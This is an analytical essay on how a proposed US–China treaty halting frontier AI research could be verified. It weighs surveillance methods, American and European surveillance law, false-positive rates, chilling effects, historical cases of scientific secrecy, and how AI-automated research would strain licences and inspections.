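The mildest measure is a declaration of employment, in which a researcher or her employer tells an agency where she works and what she works on. Starting in 1994, the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow learned this about many former Soviet weapons scientists by paying them to do civilian research. In an interview the agency asks for more, but the researcher knows she is being questioned and in most democracies can decline. An interview still carries some risk for an honest but nervous person, because a misstatement could be mistaken for a lie, and lying to a federal agent is a crime in the United States even without an oath.

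Whistleblower rewards pay researchers' colleagues to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. Insiders can reveal what other methods miss. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff from the early 1970s, and Western governments learned its scale only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. But with rewards on offer, everyone in a laboratory knows that a colleague could profit from reporting them.

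Records of who contacts whom, often called metadata, omit what people say but still reveal a great deal. In a study published in 2016, Stanford researchers used the phone records of 823 volunteers to infer, from the calls alone, that one had a heart condition and another probably owned a particular kind of rifle. Interception exposes the messages themselves. Access to a phone or laptop exposes almost everything its owner has stored, including unsent drafts.

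| Measure | What officials learn | Does the researcher know? | Place in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of employment | Employer and field | Yes | Article IX |
| Interview | What she chooses to tell them | Yes | Article IX |
| Whistleblower reward | What a colleague chooses to tell them | Usually not | Article X and notes |
| Contact records | Whom she contacts, when and how often | No | Intelligence gathering, Article X |
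| Interception of content | What she says and writes | No | Intelligence gathering, Article X |
| Access to devices | Nearly everything she keeps | Not if officials do it remotely | Intelligence gathering, Article X |

Encryption forces officials to use methods lower in this table. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company that carries it has no readable copy to hand over. The company still has records of accounts and connections, but officials must get into the sender's or recipient's phone to read the messages.

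### The MIRI draft's "non-invasive" aim

Under Article IX, each state would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in fields close to Restricted Research, explains what the rules forbid and punishes violations. Researchers who accidentally discover a forbidden method could report it through a secure channel. The treaty's Research Controls division could arrange for American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, track the employment of people who used to do restricted work, and place auditors in risky organisations such as former AI companies. Article X protects whistleblowers from retaliation, voids any secrecy agreement that would stop them from speaking, and offers them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying them, though they recognise that governments may see this as paying citizens to defect.

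Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because few people have the necessary skills, "likely only thousands or tens of thousands". The people who matter most to the leading models may number only in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. But Scher and colleagues also estimate that the main hardware companies employ about a million people, and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The smaller figures apply to today's leading models, which need large teams. Scher and colleagues admit that an alternative approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and those researchers could come from the millions with only basic knowledge.

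The draft lets a researcher's home state oversee her interview to prevent misconduct. This protects an American from a bullying Chinese official, but it also puts a Chinese official in the room when an American asks a Chinese engineer about secret projects, so the engineer may not speak freely. Arms inspectors know this problem well. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief United Nations weapons inspector in Iraq, reported that his team had asked eleven people for private interviews in Baghdad and that all of them had insisted on having an Iraqi official present.

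Scher and colleagues say that verification should use non-invasive measures. Declarations and interviews mostly fit that aim, but intelligence gathering, the first method they mention, does not. Their draft relies on "national technical means", an arms-control term for a state's own tools for checking on others from a distance. During the Cold War these were mainly satellites and listening posts, and photographing a missile silo did not intrude on anyone's private life. The draft's definition also includes "cyber" and "signals" capabilities, which in practice means hacking and interception. To monitor a few people with an idea, a state would have to use those tools on their messages.

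States would also promise not to interfere with one another's technical means and not to conceal things deliberately. These promises suit missile silos, but under them a government that helped its scientists encrypt their email could be accused of a breach. The draft also gives researchers' disclosures weak protection. Article IX asks the division to keep sensitive information confidential in its reports, but Article X has the treaty's technical body give both Washington and Beijing everything it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese-born researcher in Boston told an inspector about her contacts, the Chinese government would receive that information too.

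The draft treaty might add little to foreign espionage. As Scher and colleagues could reply, both countries already spy on each other's laboratories, and the draft does not oblige anyone to spy. But a government would have to expand monitoring at home to show that its own citizens were complying.

### What American judges require

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that FBI agents needed a warrant to record a man's calls with a microphone fixed to the outside of a phone booth, even though they never entered it. Since then, courts have usually asked whether a person reasonably expects privacy, so the government normally needs a warrant to read a researcher's email, and a judge grants one only on probable cause. Since 2014, police have also generally needed a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest.

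In 1972, a few years after *Katz*, the Supreme Court held without dissent that the government needs a judge's approval to wiretap domestic groups in the name of security. The case is known as *Keith*, after the trial judge, Damon Keith. With only the Attorney General's approval, the government had wiretapped Lawrence Plamondon, a radical accused of bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and it argued that national security wiretaps did not require a warrant. The Court left open what the rule should be for foreign powers and their agents, and suggested that Congress could write a looser standard for domestic security than for ordinary crime. Congress has never done so, but a government enforcing a treaty might ask it to.

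Records of who contacts whom have less legal protection than the contents of messages. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect the privacy of the numbers people dial, because callers give those numbers to the phone company. The Court limited that reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling five to four that officials need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location records. *Carpenter* left the 1979 decision in place and did not address collection for national security, so it is unclear how the ruling would apply to records of which AI researchers email one another. Officials can also buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a judge's approval.

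An order that researchers list their collaborators might fail under the First Amendment. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the NAACP's membership lists, because members had faced reprisals when people learned who they were.

If officials suspected that the student in Pittsburgh was still testing her optimiser, Title I of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying inside the United States, would not help them, because it requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could seek a criminal wiretap if Congress made the research a crime and added it to the list of offences that justify one, but they would need evidence against her in particular. These rules work reasonably well when there is already a suspect. To verify compliance, however, officials would have to look for suspects among tens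 of thousands of people, and American law makes it hard to do that by reading their messages.

### Section 702 and its lapse in 2026

The main exception is for foreigners abroad. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect the messages of non-Americans outside the country from American phone, email and cloud companies without a separate court order for each target. A special court approved the procedures once a year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news summary, reports a government estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. Officials could easily treat information about treaty violations as foreign intelligence, so they could target a researcher in Lausanne who uses an American email service.

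If she writes to a co-author in Pittsburgh, his replies enter the database too, and the FBI may then search for his name without a warrant. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, counts 119,383 such searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The Director of National Intelligence's office called the 34% rise from 2024 to 2025 a slight increase. These counts may be incomplete. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, describes press reports of an unpublished ruling in which the court faulted agencies for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging the searches.

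In February 2025 a federal district court held, in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, that the government needs a warrant for these searches unless an established exception applies. It was the first court to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, and an appeals court in New York is now considering the government's practice. Intelligence officials say a warrant rule would slow urgent work on terrorism and espionage. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January 2026 that requiring a second approval for information the government had already collected lawfully would be a mistake.

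Congress debated this question for much of 2026 without settling it. In April the House rejected a five-year renewal with some changes, then blocked an unchanged 18-month renewal (Kim, 2026, *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*, CNN). On 29 April the House passed a three-year bill that had no warrant rule. The bill required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and allowed up to five years in prison for deliberate misuse, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The Senate would not accept an unrelated ban on a government digital currency that House leaders had attached, so both chambers passed a 45-day extension instead. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone.

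A last attempt at a short extension of FISA Section 702 failed in the House on 11 June, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the statute's automatic repeal took effect the next day. Collection continued because any order already in force stays valid until it expires, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants a warrant rule, dates the court's latest approval to 17 March 2026, so collection could run until March 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign messages collected. Congress had not renewed the law by late November. If it never does, the government will generally need an individual Title I order for each target.

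If Congress passed a temporary law for monitoring researchers, its expiry date would have to end the surveillance orders as well as the statute. Otherwise, monitoring could continue for most of a year after the law lapsed.

### *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*

European human-rights law permits more collection than *Katz* might suggest, but it sets conditions on how officials do it. Campaign groups and journalists challenged Britain's bulk interception of international communications after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed British and American surveillance programmes in 2013. In May 2021 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that bulk interception does not in itself violate the right to private life. It found that Britain's system did violate that right, because a minister rather than an independent body authorised the interception, warrant applications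 did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and nobody had to approve in advance the terms linked to particular people. The court also found that the system gave journalists' confidential material too little protection. By then Britain had replaced the law with one that requires a judicial commissioner's approval.

The court was not persuaded that collecting contact records in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content. It wrote its rules on bulk interception mainly for foreign intelligence, so a state that used the method to monitor one profession at home would have to justify this new purpose. Academics could argue that their unpublished work needs the same protection as journalists' sources.

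### Most of the people flagged would be innocent

Suppose a government uses software to screen the contacts and messages of 30,000 researchers, 30 of whom are breaking the rules. The software catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the accuracy is optimistic for software that has to recognise forbidden ideas.

The screen flags 27 of the 30 violators. It also flags 1% of the other 29,970 people, or about 300. The share of flagged people who are guilty is

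*P* = (30 × 0.9) / (30 × 0.9 + 29,970 × 0.01) = 27 / 326.7,

which is about 8%. More than nine in ten of the people under suspicion have done nothing wrong, and three violators have escaped notice.

| Violators among 30,000 | Innocent people flagged | Violators caught | False alarms | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3 | 300 | 1% |
| 30 | 1% | 27 | 300 | 8% |
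| 300 | 1% | 270 | 297 | 48% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 27 | 30 | 47% |

Cutting the error rate tenfold would still leave the odds at about even. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise the share from 8% to about 89%, because it would clear nearly all of the 300. But a second check is rarely independent. An investigator may suspect someone for the same reason the software flagged them, such as their use of encrypted messages.

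Repeating the screen would increase the harm to honest researchers. If the software ran monthly and its errors were independent, 11% of honest researchers (about 3,400 people) would be flagged at least once in a year, and 70% within ten years. If the errors fell on the same people each time, a small group, probably including recent immigrants with relatives and colleagues abroad, would be under permanent suspicion.

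It is also hard to say what the software should look for. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The silence was informative because other fields were still publishing. Under a research ban, thousands of people would stop publishing on training methods at once, so silence would not identify the few who kept working in secret.

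### Reading less after Snowden

People who think they are being watched may give up lawful activity, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Jonathon Penney tested for this in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). He tracked monthly page views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the articles from keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. After Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, views fell abruptly by 20% to 30%, depending on the model, and a rising trend became a falling one. Views of less sensitive articles showed no comparable drop.

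The design cannot rule out other causes. News drives traffic to articles like these, and the Boston Marathon bombing happened two months before the disclosures, so some of the fall may be a return to normal. Page views also don't show who stopped reading. A separate study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker gives the result some support. They compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after June 2013, and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

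Reading an encyclopaedia is still a long way from choosing a research topic, and the best evidence on scientists comes from a different programme.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to fight economic espionage. Some of its cases were serious, such as that of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets. But many of the academics it charged were accused of hiding Chinese funding or posts, rather than spying. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, which understates the government's success because some cases were still pending and some defendants were abroad, out of reach.

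The prosecution of Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, shows what close monitoring can do to an innocent person. FBI agents followed him and his son for nearly two years and found no spying. Prosecutors charged him with fraud over an undisclosed Chinese affiliation. At the trial, an agent admitted giving the university false information about him. The jury deadlocked, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was convicted at trial, but judges had thrown out every count by 2024. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was convicted in 2021 of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative, the program behind these cases, in February 2022, saying that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

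Surveys suggest the fear spread well beyond the accused. In 2021 the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organisation, surveyed 1,949 scientists at leading research universities. About 51% of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a 2023 paper by Yu Xie and colleagues, reported a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72% felt unsafe as researchers, and 61% had thought of leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. Frightened people may be more likely to answer such surveys, which would inflate the percentages, but this would not easily explain the wide gap between the two groups in the first survey.

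Scientists' later behaviour is better evidence than their statements. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied a related campaign, the National Institutes of Health's investigations of grant holders' foreign ties from 2018, using publications by more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. Researchers who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues from other countries, and the gap widened when the team weighted papers by citations. Xie's group also estimated that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the initiative began, with about two-thirds of them going to China. The pandemic, visa restrictions and better pay in China probably account for some of that, and no study has cleanly separated the causes.

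Supporters of a halt could defend monitoring as a way to discourage research only if the research it discouraged was forbidden. The China Initiative mostly frightened people who had done nothing wrong. In AI, those people would include safety researchers whose methods resemble capabilities work, and foreign-born students who can lose a visa more easily than they can win a lawsuit. People determined to break the ban would presumably be less deterred by monitoring, since they have already accepted the risk of prison.

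American courts would give little weight to evidence that monitoring inhibits people if that were the only harm shown. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that people who felt inhibited by the Army's monitoring of political activity could not sue on that basis alone. In 2013 it ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared collection under Section 702 could not sue either, because they could not prove that anyone had intercepted their communications.

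### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for far more surveillance than any of this. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a future one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could release the same energy by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, a few would want to do it, and the threat of punishment would not stop someone willing to die.

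Bostrom concludes that a world like that could survive only if it could stop nearly every attempt in advance. He describes one way to do this, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, and AI systems scan the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He does not recommend building this system now, and he acknowledges that it could entrench a despot. He argues only that if a technology makes such attempts possible, the alternative to pervasive surveillance may be ruin.

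The economist Bryan Caplan had already described the main danger on the other side in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past totalitarian states fell or softened partly because leaders died, rivals outperformed them and subjects could compare their lives with others'. Better surveillance and a single world authority would weaken all those pressures, so a dictatorship might last indefinitely, which Caplan also counts as a global catastrophe. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism (the view that the far future should dominate our moral choices), objects to the reasoning itself in *Against Longtermism* (2021). If the stakes include all of humanity's future, a small chance of preventing extinction can seem to justify almost any intrusion on people alive today. Bostrom could rightly answer that Caplan's danger belongs in the same calculation, but nobody knows how to estimate the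 probability of either catastrophe, so the conclusion depends heavily on which one a person finds easier to imagine.

AI research does not yet fit Bostrom's example, because a new training method does no harm without chips, and governments can look for chips without listening to anyone. It will fit better as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues propose watching a limited number of researchers partly so that governments never have to consider watching every home computer. That looks reasonable if the research restrictions hold. If the methods spread anyway, the state would already be monitoring researchers and would have a strong argument for extending surveillance to home computers. If that surveillance covered eight billion people, a screen that wrongly flagged one person in a million each day would produce 8,000 daily false alarms.

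## How long could these instruments hold back a new idea?

Licences and bans aim to stop people from making a discovery, while prepublication review and classification only limit how they share it. Both approaches delay outsiders' use of a new method, but by very different amounts.

### Why a head start runs out

Suppose the leading laboratories cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold a year and publish nothing, while outsiders get each method two years later, through leaks or their own work. Outsiders then need 3² = 9 times as much computation as the leaders to build an equally capable model. But the computation they need also falls threefold a year, so the ninefold gap delays them by only two years. If the leaders need 10²⁴ FLOP for a capability today, they will need 10²² FLOP, the MIRI draft's lower threshold, in 4.2 years, and outsiders will reach that threshold in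 6.2 years.

If secrecy keeps outsiders *L* years behind and efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, outsiders need *r*ᴸ times as much computation as they otherwise would. But secrecy delays the failure of the threshold only once, by *L* years. Slowing research adds to the delay for as long as research stays slow.

| Effect of the restriction | Yearly fall in outsiders' computation | Years until outsiders need only 10²² FLOP |
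|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 4.2 |
| Secrecy, two-year lag | 3× | 6.2 |
| Secrecy, five-year lag | 3× | 9.2 |
| Research at half speed | 1.7× | 8.4 |
| Research at a quarter of its speed | 1.3× | 16.8 |

Secrecy does not slow the leaders, who still reach 10²² FLOP in 4.2 years. It could keep a threshold effective against outsiders for decades only if they kept falling further behind, which would happen if they depended on the leaders' publications and could discover little themselves. Past attempts at secrecy give some idea of how often outsiders are that dependent.

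### The fission papers

Physicists tried to keep nuclear fission secret before any government asked them to. In March 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which might split further nuclei in a chain reaction. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to have the *Physical Review* hold their papers, and leading British physicists agreed to support the plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, and copies would go privately to laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

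Frédéric Joliot's three-man group in Paris refused to join the secrecy agreement. It had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and wrongly thought that an American press release had revealed the rest. In April it published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which ended the agreement. Physicists in Britain and Germany read the estimate and wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed.

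American secrecy worked better in 1940, with Europe at war. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors in February. In late spring he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors could produce a new element (later named plutonium) suitable for bombs. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, of Berkeley, reporting the first step of Turner's process. They had not seen the connection with fission, and self-censorship fails when authors don't recognise the danger.

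Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send uranium papers to a committee of physicists. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, dates his first proposal to April. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit. Control was easier because one editor's office handled nearly every important American physics paper. The restrictions lasted until after the war. In spring 1946, according to APS News (2024), the Army said it wished to loosen them.

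### Did secrecy mislead the Germans?

The strongest claim for this secrecy concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In April 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few, and Columbia kept the result secret. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption, and the German project turned to heavy water but never had enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. Mark and Scher cite a similar account as a precedent for AI.

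Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), after recalculating the wartime measurements. They put absorption at 3.2 millibarns (a unit for how readily a nucleus captures a neutron) for pure carbon, 4.1 for the best American graphite and 7.7 for Bothe's, which he had reported as 9.2. His graphite was much worse than the American graphite, mostly because it contained boron. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. The German army knew about the impurity in February 1942 but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

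Germany had also lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, in January 1940, and it needed its remaining coke for steel. The Americans succeeded largely because an oil company in Pennsylvania happened to produce unusually pure coke. Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 was close to the modern one mostly by luck, since his team got 4.9 when it repeated the measurement in 1942. If the Germans had seen his figure, they might have searched harder for clean graphite, but Park and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that they could have made enough. A shortage of materials probably held them back more than American secrecy did.

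### What the Soviet Union learned anyway

The lack of fission papers in the journals alerted Georgy Flyorov, who wrote to Stalin in 1942 urging a Soviet bomb project. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The censorship itself was public. A wartime item in TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced it and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

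Spies mattered more. In *David Holloway's Interview*, from the same museum, the historian of the Soviet bomb says that a secret British report reached Moscow in October 1941, about six months before Flyorov wrote to Stalin. The report concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the Soviet police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap, and officials did nothing with it for nearly a year.

Holloway also describes how physicists in Britain and the Soviet Union independently discovered, within about a year of each other, that a bomb would need only kilograms of enriched uranium. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a paper on calculating critical mass, the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction. He and Otto Frisch then realised how little uranium a bomb would need, and told the British government in secret. In 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov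 Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the same published paper to calculate a critical mass of ten kilograms.

The Soviet Union started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, each four years after the Americans. Its spies had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Chernyshev (2025), of the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, calls intelligence "paramount" up to 1945, even though his article celebrates Soviet science. He adds that deciding earlier to build the bomb would hardly have sped it up, because the country lacked uranium.

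The hydrogen bomb is a better test of independent discovery. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in the New York Review of Books in 1995, noted that Klaus Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb was misleading and that Holloway had found no evidence of later leaks. Soviet physicists still arrived at a design similar to the American one and tested it in November 1955, three years after the first American test.

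### Public-key cryptography

In older encryption systems, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange messages. In 1970 James Ellis, at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, worked out that this was unnecessary in principle, since a recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep another for unlocking them. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a newly hired GCHQ mathematician, found a practical way to do it. A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a way for strangers to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ kept all three discoveries secret.

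Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published Ellis's idea and Williamson's method from Stanford in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found essentially the same method as Cocks, now known as RSA. GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that its staff had made these discoveries first, and by then online shops relied on the public version. Nobody has shown that anything leaked. The Americans wanted to solve the same problem and had the same mathematics.

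Secrecy has sometimes lasted longer. While designing a government cipher in 1974, IBM researchers learned of a powerful code-breaking technique, differential cryptanalysis, and kept quiet about it at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Shamir published it in 1990, sixteen years later. For most of that time, few people outside intelligence agencies studied ciphers. These histories probably understate how long secrets last, because they cannot include secrets that nobody has rediscovered or disclosed.

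### How quickly do AI laboratories catch up?

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but it did not publish the method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, showed a similar model in November. In January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched o1 on several math and coding tests, and published the model's weights and a paper explaining the method. Within days a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model for about $30.

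DeepSeek took about four months after o1's release to match OpenAI's secret method, and others copied DeepSeek's published method on a small scale within days. But secrecy protected OpenAI's lead for longer than four months. Reuters had reported in November 2023 on Q*, the OpenAI project that led to o1, so the lead lasted at least fourteen months. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. If so, OpenAI revealed some of what it was hiding by releasing the product.

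| Discovery | First | Matched elsewhere | Gap | Known help from the first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption, the idea | GCHQ, 1970 | Stanford, 1976 | 6 years | None |
| RSA method | GCHQ, 1973 | MIT, 1977 | 4 years | None |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years | None |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years | Spies and an official report |
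| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years | No useful leaks found |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4 months from release | OpenAI's product was on sale |

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the frontier by about three months. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause without China would gain around six months. If progress is threefold a year, a seven-month lag is equivalent to a 1.9-fold difference in computation, and if it is tenfold, a 3.8-fold difference. Chinese laboratories also have fewer advanced chips, so their lag in methods alone is probably shorter than their lag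 in capability.

News that something works is a large hint. Soviet physicists had that hint after Hiroshima, and every laboratory had it once o1 was on sale. Under a halt, nobody could legally sell a new frontier model, so outsiders would have fewer hints and rediscovery would take longer than these estimates suggest.

### Independent discovery, departing staff and other countries

If *n* groups are working on a problem and each has a probability *p* of finding a particular idea in a year, the average wait until one of them finds it is about

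*T* = 1 / (*n* × *p*).

Suppose 200 groups are looking for an idea and each has a 2% chance of finding it in a given year. On average, one of them will find it in about three months. A ban that stopped 90% of the groups would lengthen the wait to two and a half years, and one that stopped 99% would lengthen it to 25 years. Classifying the result after one group has found it would leave the other 199 still looking. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

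The formula also assumes that the groups work independently, but they read one another's papers. When open publication stops, each group has less to build on, so *p* falls too. Secrecy can slow discovery somewhat, as wartime patent orders did.

The last few groups matter most, and many of them would be in countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that a US–China deal without global enforcement would last only until the next-closest country caught up, "likely in a couple of years". They would press holdouts with export controls on chips, then sanctions, and as a last resort would disrupt their projects. They would not rely on keeping methods secret from these countries.

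Employees also take secrets with them when they change jobs. California, where several leading laboratories are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, including some who had worked on o1. Even without taking documents, a researcher who remembers which of ten approaches worked saves the new employer most of the effort. If 100 people know a method and each has an independent 1% chance of passing it on in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A government could forbid such moves, but that would restrict people's careers to protect companies' secrets.

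### When AI systems do the research

Licences and inspections become less useful as AI systems take over more of the work, because a licence belongs to a named person and an inspector needs someone to interview. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though humans still supervise that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, but OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

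Both companies report these figures about themselves, and both sell the systems the figures describe. Anthropic also used its own models to judge which work Claude had led. The share of code is a particularly weak measure, since a model can write most of a program that tests a human's idea. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months still deserves attention, even if the true level is half as high.

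A law could make anyone who instructs an AI system to do forbidden research responsible for the result, but catching that person would be harder. A secret project that once needed 150 researchers might need only ten, leaving fewer people who could report it and fewer messages for officials to intercept. An AI system might also come across a forbidden method while doing permitted work, before anyone had decided to look for one.

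Such a project would still need computation, so officials would have to watch inference, the running of a finished model, as well as training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that AI able to automate much of AI development would call for controls on inference, and that these would be more invasive than the rules in their draft. Inference is harder to police by counting chips because it needs far fewer of them. If 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, generated 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, and each AI agent used 50, the cluster could run 100 agents continuously. Those agents would also need chips for their experiments, which would leave less computation for generating new ideas. How much they could achieve depends on how many experiments algorithmic research needs, which nobody has settled.

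Automation would also shorten every estimate of how long a threshold lasts. If it doubled the speed of research, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the 4.2 years would shrink to 2.1. Outsiders two years behind would then need 81 times the leaders' computation, but the delay itself would be no longer.

### Could partial restraint be enough?

A defender of research limits could reply that they only have to slow progress enough for limits on chips to keep working, not stop every discovery. A ban that halved the speed of research would stretch the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP to 8.4 years. If officials also lowered the unmonitored threshold tenfold, to 10²¹ FLOP, the fall to that level would take 12.6 years. The largest unregistered cluster would shrink in proportion, to about 1.6 H100s, or between five and sixteen home computers. That would inconvenience small firms and some hobbyists,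 but inspectors would not yet have to look at ordinary PCs.

The two limits also support each other. A cap on training slows research, and slower research gives officials more time before they have to lower the cap. Together they could plausibly sustain a halt of five or ten years, provided that automation does not cancel the slowdown. Scher and colleagues think a halt may need to last decades. For that, the ban would have to slow research to a quarter of its present speed or less and cover nearly every country.

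Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent. Mark and Scher point out that much of the basic science behind the bomb was public and that building one took infrastructure. The main secrets lasted only a few years, yet just nine states have nuclear weapons eighty years later, in large part because of controls on materials. A bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas controls on chips would weaken as algorithms improved.

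## How could these powers be used for political control, and which safeguards help?

If a halt lasted for decades, future officials would inherit these powers, and some would want to use them for other purposes. Governments have refused scientists permission to work or travel because of their politics, suppressed a whole field of science, and required official approval for papers on embarrassing subjects. Several did so under laws written for a different purpose.

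### Oppenheimer's clearance and Pauling's passport

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, advised the Atomic Energy Commission in 1949 not to rush into building a hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance. Its charges listed his opposition to the bomb and his communist friends and relatives, most of whom it had known about when it cleared him in 1947. A three-member board found him loyal but recommended, two to one, against restoring the clearance. In June 1954, the day before the clearance was due to expire, the commission agreed, four to one, citing defects in his character.

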